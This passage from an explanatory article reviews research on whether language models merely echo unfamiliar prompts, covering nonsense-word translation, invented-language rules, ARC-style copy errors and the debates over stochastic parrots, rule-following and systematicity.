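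These are chosen examples, so they show that models can sometimes do the task but not how often. They are still hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can only repeat such unfamiliar text, because the model replaced "sprarb", "phlaint" and "strith" with sensible English words even though the training data contains nothing useful about those strings.

### Results from 150 passages

Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested the same ability more systematically in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*. They used 50 passages each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, and reported results for GPT-5.1 with a medium amount of reasoning.

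They measured success with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If *a* and *b* are the embeddings of the original and the translation, their cosine similarity is

Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√(Σᵢ *a*ᵢ²) × √(Σᵢ *b*ᵢ²)),

which is 1 for identical texts. The average was 0.59. For comparison, Lupyan and Yang matched each translation with a random original from the same genre, which gave an average of 0.43. The translations were therefore clearly related to their own originals, but on average they covered only a little over a quarter of the distance between that baseline and a perfect score.

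Mid-range similarity scores are hard to interpret. One sentence described an old mare grazing on a sunny hillside. Translated alone, it became a woman pacing in a small room, with a similarity of 0.37. With more of the passage as context, it became a young person playing near a path, and the similarity rose to 0.64, although it still had no horse or grass. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details.

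An excerpt from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, almost certainly because the model knew the book. To see how much prior exposure mattered, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in the training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The passages from training sources averaged 0.69 and the student passages 0.61, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for familiar passages.

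An unpublished essay can also have a well-known subject. One essay was about a film whose main character is called Chow Mo-wan, and the nonsense version of his name was "Wourge Phrear-gwurr". The model translated the essay's opening as "we meet a man, Chow, who moves into an apartment building with his wife". It can only have got "Chow" by recognising the film, so the inference, though impressive, relied on knowledge of the film as well as on grammar.

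Lupyan and Yang then removed more cues. Accuracy fell when they also replaced auxiliary verbs, with or without prepositions, and when they removed punctuation or both capitals and numbers. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" did not lower the average, even though this hid which words were repeated. But the results varied more, as some passages became unrecoverable and others became easier to translate.

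Only reasoning models succeeded at the task. Instruction-tuned models without reasoning did it badly, and base models could not do it at all. Lupyan and Yang mention this in a footnote but do not describe what the unsuccessful models wrote. Those replies would be a good place to look for word-for-word repetition of the prompt.

The results also don't show how often the model would have left a nonsense word in the translation if the prompt hadn't told it not to. The study gives no score for an unchanged copy of the nonsense passage, and such a copy might score well above zero.

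Failing this task is weak evidence that someone does not understand English. Lupyan and Yang expect that most readers could not make sense of these passages. In an earlier experiment they describe, adults read a children's story of about 600 words with the content words replaced. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which replaced "cricket", compared with none of the people who had not read the story.

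### Playing The Gostak

The model had only one chance to translate each of the passages so far, and the text was fixed. In *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure game, the player can instead learn from the results of each action. The game's grammar is English, but most of its vocabulary is invented, and players have to type commands in that vocabulary.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had a model describe its situation, explain its thinking and issue a command at each turn of the game. The game rejected its first two commands, "Inspect glauds" and "Look glauds", with the reply "That's not a dape I recognise". The model then tried "Vorl glauds", which worked and brought up a prompt to choose one of five glauds. The printed log doesn't show where the model got "vorl", which could have come from the game's opening text or from training.

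After ten minutes of play, the model defined "dape" as a valid command and "gostak" as the character the player controls, and both definitions seem right. Some others were too vague to check, such as an action "related to interaction with gitches". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe the meanings as roughly correct but give no score. Players have published Gostak dictionaries that may be in the training data, but models without web access could not translate the vocabulary until they had played the game.

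In its first description of the scene, the model repeated almost word for word that "a gomway deaves to kiloff and kirf, gombing a samilen to its hoff". The prompt had told the model to describe where it was, and the model then tried new commands and changed them when they didn't work, so the repetition was not a failure.

### When the grammar is unfamiliar too

Jabberwockified English keeps English grammar. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on translation between English and 21 existing constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. The instruction is still to translate, but their grammar may be unfamiliar as well as their words.

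The ten open-weight models translated better when the language took its vocabulary from natural languages. On a 0 to 100 scale of overlap with a correct translation, they averaged 35.2 when translating these languages into English and 14.5 for languages with a newly invented vocabulary. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. Some of the gap may come from copying, because Interlingua sentences already contain words that look English, such as "human". For comparison, Jeong and colleagues plot the score for returning each source sentence unchanged.

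Models could also use vocabulary supplied in the prompt. When Jeong and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B dictionary entries for translation into English, its score rose by 9.8 points for languages with invented vocabularies and by 5.1 points for the others. Part of the difficulty was therefore not knowing what the words meant, which is a different problem from being unable to interpret the instruction.

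### Seeing odd letters and being told to use them

Unfamiliar instructions test the popular claim more directly. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages in ordinary English and asked models to write in them, without showing any correct output. They have so far reported results for five rules and two controls. They searched public training collections for distinctive parts of the prompts and answers and found no relevant matches.

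The test covered five model settings: GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode, the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-32B, and Llama-3-70B, a base model. (A table of model details lists GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o.) Each produced 50 replies per rule at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

Under one rule, the words of the new language consist of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD, with optional vowels. The prompt lists about 65 pairs and asks for a 20-sentence story in the language. A reply full of these pairs might mean that the model is following the rule, or just that it is more likely to write letters it has recently seen.

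Two control prompts help separate these explanations. The first is an instruction to write an ordinary story, with no mention of the pairs. The second includes the same list and a statement that a language could be built from it, but the instruction is to write a story in English. If seeing the pairs were enough to make a model use them, the second prompt should produce about as many of them as the real rule does.

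The table gives the median percentage of letter pairs in each reply that came from the list. "Cleaned" means the researchers removed text that was not part of the answer. GPT-4o's figures were the same before and after cleaning.

| Model | Ordinary story | List shown, English requested | List to be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo, cleaned | 0.0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen with reasoning, cleaned | 0.0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |
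| OLMo, raw | 0.0 | 3.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen with reasoning, raw | 0.0 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen without reasoning, raw | 0.0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama, raw | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

Each of GPT-4o's 50 replies to the rule contained a larger share of odd pairs than any of its 50 replies to the English request. Even a perfect reply can fall short of 100% odd pairs, because joining VF and PX also creates the pair FP. Seeing the list had a small effect on every model, but being told to use it had a far larger effect on all except Llama.

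Llama used the odd pairs more often under the rule than in an ordinary story. But its results did not differ reliably between when it was only shown the list and when it was told to use it, so this rule gives little evidence that the base model followed the instruction.

This is a good control because it shows that the instruction determined whether the models used the list, which is more than repeating the prompt would require. But the measure checks only the letters, so it doesn't test whether the models could express a meaning in the language. A model could score well by copying pairs from the list in a new order. The language has no dictionary, so nobody can tell whether a string such as "XJ QV ZJ" is part of a story.

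### Removing repeated prompt text

Repeating the list from the prompt could distort these results by adding odd letter pairs to a reply that should be in English. English reasoning or explanation could also distort them, by lowering the share of odd pairs in a reply that should be full of them.

Zimmerman and colleagues cleaned some replies by hand and others with a program. They agreed on what to remove by reviewing sample outputs together. For the replies cleaned by a program, they checked three at random per rule and model. While reading the outputs, they noticed that Qwen with reasoning frequently repeated the prompt verbatim, but they don't give a rate. The raw outputs included Qwen's reasoning, so many of these copies may have been restatements made before it answered.

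They report that the repetition inflated Qwen's use of odd pairs when the prompt asked for English. Cleaning out the repeated text did lower the median from 3.0% to 2.1%, but it raised the mean from 3.4% to 5.3%, and in at least one cleaned reply, 63% of the pairs came from the list. Cleaning also shortened the replies, so any remaining odd pairs made up a larger share of the total.

Copying may not be the only source of the repeated text in the raw replies. In the English control, none of the 150 raw replies from OLMo and the two Qwen settings had a rate below 1.7%. One copy of the list in a reply of 2,000 letter pairs would contribute about 3%, so the figures are roughly what we would expect if every saved reply contained the prompt. The models might have copied it each time, or the software might have saved it along with the reply, as can happen with open models. It would be worth checking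 the saved files for that problem before citing this study as evidence of prompt echo.

### Adding verbs and translating between invented languages

Two other rules require the model to put an extra verb marked with "-qw" beside every main verb. A correct sentence might be "The baker opened whistleqw the shop". The first rule describes the extra verb only as irrelevant to the meaning. The second adds that it should feel random and be unrelated to the main verb.

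Two further rules involve translation. In the one called translate-1, the model has to translate between two invented languages. The source sentence "Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw" means that Mary spoke to her mother. The model has to make three changes:

1. The second language puts the verb before the object, so the verb moves to the middle.
2. The ending "-qw" marks the past in the first language but the future in the second. The past ending is now "-jx", so the verb becomes "gjyqazkjx".
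3. The second language describes a mother as "she-before-Mary", which is "pxmqiMary".

The answer is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary". A model that copied the verb unchanged would have written that Mary *will* speak.

The hardest rule, dan-1, uses only digits and punctuation. It turns "Her mother's cat was happy" into `354075608095!-`. "Her" is 354 (pronoun, female, possession), "mother's" is 756, "cat" is 8 and "was happy" is 95!, with a zero for each space and a dash at the end. The prompt spells out the digits as words and names the punctuation marks, so no part of the answer appears in the prompt for the model to copy.

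The table shows the cosine similarity between the paired verbs and how closely the translations matched the correct answers. The verb similarities for the second version are calculated from published scores that appear to be 1 minus the similarity. For translate-1, the score combines exact matches with closeness to the answer, and Zimmerman and colleagues describe it as exploratory. The last column shows the median similarity to the correct answer.

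| Model | Verbs, first version | Verbs, told to be unrelated | translate-1 | dan-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Qwen without reasoning | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.32 | At most 0.06 |
| OLMo | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first version, models usually added a verb that meant nearly the same as the main one. The second version asked for an unrelated verb, and the similarity between the two verbs fell sharply in every model, including Llama. The models followed the rest of the rule less well. GPT-4o once wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which marks the wrong verb, and some replies put the "qw" ending on words that weren't verbs. Models also marked fewer verbs correctly than in the first version.

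On dan-1, only Qwen with reasoning came close to the correct answer in a typical reply, and it sometimes produced exact matches on the translation rules. GPT-4o and Qwen without reasoning still did better than random strings. OLMo and Llama showed no clear sign of following the rule.

The failures varied a lot. Llama sometimes repeated part of the instructions over and over, which is both copying and looping. It also wrote endlessly nested section numbers, fragments that looked like research papers, and religious advice about marriage. Qwen sometimes used its whole token limit on reasoning and never reached an answer. Zimmerman and colleagues have not yet counted these failures, so copying could be common or rare among them.

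### Whether shallower cues could explain the shift

A partial move towards the requested pattern doesn't prove that a model represented the whole rule. The English control in the letter-pair test ends with a request for a story in English, while the real rule ends with a request for one in "this language". Those few words could change a model's output even if most of the description had no effect. Similarly, the word "random" in the second verb rule might be enough to produce stranger verbs.

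Zimmerman and colleagues accept that their prompts differ in more than one respect, but argue that each group of rules removes a different shortcut. Seeing the letter pairs was not enough to make most models use them. The usual tendency to put related verbs together can't explain why models chose less related ones on request. In translation, the model has to preserve specific relationships, such as who is whose mother, while changing nearly all the symbols.

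The translation results are the strongest part of this reply, but random strings are too weak a baseline for translate-1. Of the 36 letters in the full answer, which includes a second sentence, 22 belong to "Mary" (which appears three times) or to two verb stems that the model should leave unchanged. Copying the source text would therefore get much closer to the answer than a random string would, without translating anything. An unchanged copy would be a better baseline, particularly for Llama and OLMo. This problem doesn't affect the exact matches, which require every change to be correct, or dan-1, whose answer shares no characters with the prompt.

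Zimmerman and colleagues also argue that performance fell as the rules became more complex, which they would expect if models were processing meaning. This evidence is weaker because the hardest answers were also the least like English and broke into the most tokens for their length, so a system that relied on surface patterns would probably do worse on them too.

A stricter version of the letter-pair test would give the model two lists, A and B, and tell it to write text in an invented language using only one of them. Half the prompts would ask for A and half for B, with the wording otherwise identical. If the model used A when asked for A and B when asked for B, neither exposure to the lists nor the mention of English could explain the difference.

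### Following grammatical rules one at a time

In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) tested whether models could apply stated grammatical rules to English sentences. They wrote 45 sentences and nine sets of rules. Eight sets were inspired by real languages, and the ninth, called "hard", was a deliberately unusual combination. The model changed one feature at a time, such as word order or tense, and each result became the input for the next step.

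They combined errors in word order and in grammatical markers into a single score, where 0 is perfect. The table gives the averages with and without a final review, in which the model saw a summary of the grammar and four worked examples.

| Model | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 45.9 | 34.8 |
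| GPT-5-mini | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.2 | 68.1 |

Models did worse with less familiar rules. The average error was 28.3 for the Welsh-inspired rules and 85.2 for the "hard" ones, and models made more word-order mistakes when the order was rare among the world's languages. But the "hard" rules also required more complicated markers, so rarity was not the only difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's large gains suggest that many of its early errors occurred because the exact form of the answer was unclear.

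Under the "hard" rules, the models failed in very different ways on "The children played in the park". With the review, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced nearly all the right markers in the right order, but left in an unnecessary "in". Without the review, GPT-5 returned nothing. GPT-4o-mini wrote "park the in played children the", which is the original sentence backwards with no markers added. Although this reply reuses every word, no two neighbouring words are in their original order, so a test for verbatim copying would find nothing.

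The error scores can't show how often models returned a sentence unchanged. A second model also reformatted the answers before scoring, which could have hidden small differences. Taguchi and Sproat have released their code and test sentences, so someone could rerun the task, save the reply at every step, and count unchanged sentences only where the rule required a change.

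## Judging what a result shows about understanding

A tester may find that a model really does echo some unfamiliar prompts. To conclude that the model does not understand, the tester needs an argument with at least four premises:

1. The model repeated an unfamiliar prompt word for word, although nobody had asked it to.
2. It repeated the prompt because it could not do what the prompt asked.
3. It could not do this because it failed to interpret the request.
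4. A model that fails to interpret such a request does not understand language.

The first premise is true of some prompts, but even when a prompt made echoing more likely, the small chat models that Okulska and colleagues tested usually did not echo it.

The second premise is often false. A user of davinci-instruct-beta got both a copy and a proper summary from the same input, and translation models could translate many of the sentences they had copied under beam search. To support the premise, a tester would have to show that the model still fails when it is sampled several times, given a reworded prompt, and forced to begin its output differently.

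The third premise leaves out models that can interpret a request but lack the skill or knowledge to carry it out. Someone who can't read Welsh still understands the instruction "Translate this from Welsh". A tester can check for this by keeping the instruction the same and making the material easier. If a model echoes a request to reverse the order of 40 words but correctly reverses four, it probably didn't echo the longer request because it failed to interpret the instruction.

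The fourth premise generalizes from one kind of request to all language. It also depends on what "understand" means, and under some definitions, copying a prompt is not evidence for or against understanding.

### The case for the stochastic parrot view

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define understanding as working out a speaker's communicative intent from the words. They treat meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with an intent that someone can use it to convey. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, however good its predictions become.

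They illustrate this with a story about two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates B. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus notices that they resemble earlier messages about mangoes and nails, and sends B's usual reply to those: "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help.

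Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as a stochastic parrot, "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They argue that fluent output is weak evidence against this view, because people automatically read meaning into any fluent text in a language they know. They also point to models whose high test scores depended on accidental clues. Bender and Koller describe a case in which BERT, an early Google model, did well on a test of argument comprehension but fell to chance when researchers added examples that negated part of the originals.

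Neither account predicts that a model will repeat its prompt. A stochastic parrot, by definition, recombines text from its training data, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues worry about models copying memorised training data, such as personal information, into their output. The octopus responds to an unfamiliar message with a stock reply, much like the default answers in the Morse code examples. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!", which is useless but does not repeat the prompt. People may connect the phrase "stochastic parrot" with echoing simply because real parrots repeat what they hear.

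The argument would apply equally to a model that answered every request correctly, as long as its training consisted only of predicting text. It therefore does not depend on models repeating their prompts either. Anyone who infers from such repetition that a model lacks understanding must mean a kind of understanding that can be judged from behaviour.

One objection to Bender and Koller is that patterns in text carry a lot of information about meaning. They accept that what the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intents, but deny that this is enough to work out what those intents are. The results with nonsense words and invented languages show that models can do far more with such patterns than send stock replies. A defender of their view could answer that turning "zawk" into "chair" still involves no actual chair. Some models now take images as well as text, so an argument about training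 on text alone may not fully cover them.

The main disagreement is over whether understanding requires a connection to things outside language. Tests of copying can't settle that, but they can address the narrower question of whether a model interprets an instruction, meaning that its replies change in the right way when the instruction changes, across many wordings and materials.

### People copy too

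If copying showed that a model lacked understanding, it should show the same about a person who copied. The best comparison comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, called the test input.

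In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 1,729 people on 800 puzzles, with three attempts at each. They compared people's errors with those of two systems, one built on GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives copies as a percentage of wrong answers.

| Solver | Copies of the test input | Copies of an example grid | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, training puzzles | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
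| People, evaluation puzzles | 5.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o system | – | – | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | 1.6 |

Judging from the published totals, copies of the test input made up roughly 4% of everything people submitted, right or wrong.

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, saw similar errors on a simpler set of puzzles in the same format. They interpret copies of the input and blank grids as "giving up". They distinguish these from careless slips, such as a grid one row too large, and from near misses, in which the person clearly grasped the idea but misapplied it. In a few of their puzzles, the correct answer is the unchanged test input.

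Moskvichev and colleagues inferred that people were "giving up", which is a plausible explanation. They note that failing a puzzle on purpose was always quicker than trying to solve it. In H-ARC, a button on the screen copied the test input into the answer, and people who were stuck had to use up three attempts to reach the next puzzle. For most participants, the software also rejected any wrong grid they had already submitted, so those who gave up needed three different wrong answers. This may be why some copied an example grid.

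These people probably understood the task, since they had all solved a practice puzzle and passed a quiz on the instructions. On the training puzzles, average accuracy rose from 59.9% after one attempt to 76.2% after three, which means many of the wrong first answers came from people who could solve the puzzle. LeGris and colleagues have published every submission, so a researcher could check how often people solved a puzzle immediately after submitting a copy.

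The lower rates for the two AI systems are harder to interpret. Neither had a copy button or a reason to finish early. The GPT-4o system generated about 8,000 programs and chose its answers by majority vote, which may have removed some copies. The human results show that someone who understands the task can still produce a copy, but they do not explain why a model copies.

### Equally low scores, different errors

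Models can also fail at the same grid puzzle in different ways. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could combine simple rules. In one puzzle, the rules might be that L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip, and objects near a certain grey shape grow upwards. The prompt shows each rule alone and in pairs, and the model then has to change an object to which all three apply.

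The left side of the table shows each model's accuracy, and the right side shows each type of error as a percentage of that model's errors. Other researchers had trained these versions of Llama 3B and Mistral 8B specifically on ARC-style puzzles.

| Model | Correct | Returned the input | Applied one rule | Applied two rules | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 87.2 |
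| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7 | 1.6 | 11.4 | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 5.1 | 30.9 | 13.1 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 53.4 | 28.9 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3B | 0.9 | 55.3 | 25.1 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3B after extra training | 73.7 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 67.1 | 26.2 |

Without extra training, every model solved under 3% of the puzzles, but only Llama mainly copied the input. Mistral usually applied one of the three rules. Unlike copying the input, applying one rule correctly shows that a model has used the examples in the prompt to some extent.

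Llama solved 85.9% of the puzzles when the prompt showed three examples of the full combination, so its copying does not reflect a general inability to do them. It copied the grid mostly when it had to work out the combination itself. Each change affected only one object, so most cells stayed the same and a copy was often close to the right answer, which might be why Llama copied.

The extra training used the single rules and pairs shown in the test puzzles. Afterwards, Llama almost never returned the input, and when it still made errors, it mostly applied two of the three rules. The model's size and design had not forced it to copy. But the training changed the model, so the improvement does not show that the original model could have solved the puzzles.

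### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Students may perform below their competence if they are tired, or above it if they have seen the answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to three reasoning models on the 480 ConceptARC test grids. Each model had to produce the answer grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

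In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer for the test grid. The prompt represented colours as numbers, and Gemini had treated their order as meaningful.

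When the grids were given as text, o3 produced the right grid 75.6% of the time, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Accuracy therefore made o3 look more like a human solver than it was. With images, accuracy understated how often the models could state the intended rule. o3 stated it for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

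The comparison with people is imperfect. People saw images and had no colour numbers to exploit, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. An unintended rule that fits every example isn't necessarily a mistake. Newer versions of the models exist, but the method is still useful.

A tester can similarly follow up an echo by asking the model, in a new conversation, what the request requires. A correct explanation would suggest that the model can interpret the request but failed to carry it out. However, an explanation that only paraphrases the prompt is another form of repetition, so it is better to ask a question whose answer isn't in the prompt, such as which of two new replies satisfies the request. Beger and colleagues found that over 90% of the grids they checked matched the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. An echo can't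 be checked against an explanation in this way, so the explanation shows what the model can do when asked about the request, not what happened when it echoed.

### Which rule is the model following?

Suppose a model never echoes and carries out every unfamiliar instruction in a test. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that even this would not show that it had learned the right rules. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All of that person's past sums fit addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus":

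*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

A person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. A sceptic replies that the person's earlier sums don't show whether "plus" meant addition or quus, a rule that matches addition on all of those sums but gives 5 for this one. Barman and colleagues regard a model's training data and test results as finite records of the same kind. Testing the model on unfamiliar prompts makes the record longer, but infinitely many rules still fit it.

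One reply is that a person or a model has a disposition to add, which covers sums nobody has tried yet. Barman and colleagues answer that the sceptic can ask how we know it is a disposition to add rather than to "quadd". Kripke's own solution is that a community keeps correcting its members, and this practice determines what counts as following a rule correctly. Barman and colleagues object that a model taking a test faces only a fixed set of past judgements.

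The sceptical problem applies equally to people, so it can't show that models lack something people have. It also weakens the argument that a single copied prompt shows a model follows no rule, because if the sceptic is right, even many correct answers can't establish which rule a model follows.

In their experiments, they gave models a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers and asked for every intermediate step as well as the sum. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, it may have added in some other way and filled in the steps incorrectly. A tester who checked only the sums would have overestimated how well it followed the instruction.

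Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Most of this drop could come from accumulated errors, even if the model had not learned a rule that works only for short numbers. If each digit carries the same independent risk of error, 90% accuracy on five digits implies about 48% on 35, because 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, constant risk would give a fall from 82% to about 25%, but its accuracy fell to 0%, so constant risk does not explain its drop.

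### The systematicity challenge

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that some abilities occur together. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They argued that a system that builds sentences from symbols has both abilities automatically, because it uses the same parts for both sentences. In their view, a neural network might handle both, but nothing in its basic design guarantees that it will.

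Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a small network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge. The network learned invented languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested the network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* and found three kinds of failure.

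The first involved small changes to a phrase. The network could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice" (with English words in place of the invented ones), but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice". Of 100 randomly generated phrases, it interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours and 25 under none.

The second depended on details that should not matter. On the "red surround blue" pattern, accuracy was 62% when the network had to generalise to green and 16% when it had to generalise to yellow. Shuffling the examples in the prompt, as Lake suggested, raised overall accuracy on the pattern from 46% to 64%, but Goodale and Mascarenhas regard sensitivity to their order as another failure of systematicity.

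The third concerned length. In training, each operation had produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn an operation that produced one disc or nine. It failed outside this range even when it only had to copy the exact answer from the prompt. Here a failure to copy counts as evidence against systematic ability, whereas the popular argument is that copying is evidence against understanding.

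A defender of the network could reply that people make mistakes too, so the network need only be as systematic as people are. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why the abilities occur together, and that imitating people's behaviour does not provide one. This is a fair account of the original challenge, but it means no behavioural test could meet that challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not test people on the new phrases, though they expect people would do better.

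Mondorf and colleagues got more encouraging results from the same training method. Their network, with only 5.7 million parameters, solved an average of 86.7% of puzzles that combined three transformations in ways absent from its training. Without practice at copying the example answers, accuracy fell to 69.1%. But the grid size and the number of rules never changed, so these puzzles did not test the kind of extension that Lake and Baroni's network failed at.

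Both networks were small and trained for a single task, so neither result transfers directly to large chat models. Testers can still use the same method on those models. After a model succeeds, they can swap names, change arbitrary details or lengthen the material, and see where it starts to fail.

### What different results support

Follow-up tests can make a copy rate more informative. Suppose a model copies prompts more often as they become less familiar, but less often when they include one worked example. The example may have clarified what kind of answer the user wanted, which would suggest that the model already had the ability to do the task. It may also have given the model a pattern to imitate. To distinguish these explanations, the tester can change the instruction so that it conflicts with the example, or remove the instruction.

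| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies only under greedy decoding, and random samples do the task | It can interpret the prompt, and the decoding method selects the copy | Why the copy is so probable |
| It copies but explains the task correctly when asked | It can interpret the request, at least when someone asks about it | Whether it can do the task, and whether the explanation only paraphrases the prompt |
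| The copy rate rises with distance and falls after one example | Unfamiliarity contributes to copying, and the model can use a cue about the answer | Whether it follows the instruction or imitates the example |
| The copy rate is about the same at every distance | Unfamiliarity of the kind tested has little effect | What does cause the copies |
| It copies mainly prompts that open like its usual replies | A shared opening starts the copy | Whether it could have done the task |
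| Copying stops after further training | Its design does not force it to copy | What it could do before the training |
| It rarely copies unfamiliar prompts but often answers a more common request | It does not "simply repeat" what is unfamiliar | Whether it registered the unusual part of the request |
| It keeps copying after new samples, rewording, examples and easier material, and can't identify a correct reply | It probably can't interpret this kind of request | Whether it can interpret other kinds |
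| Its replies change correctly whenever the instruction changes | It interprets instructions within the range tested | Which rule it follows outside that range |
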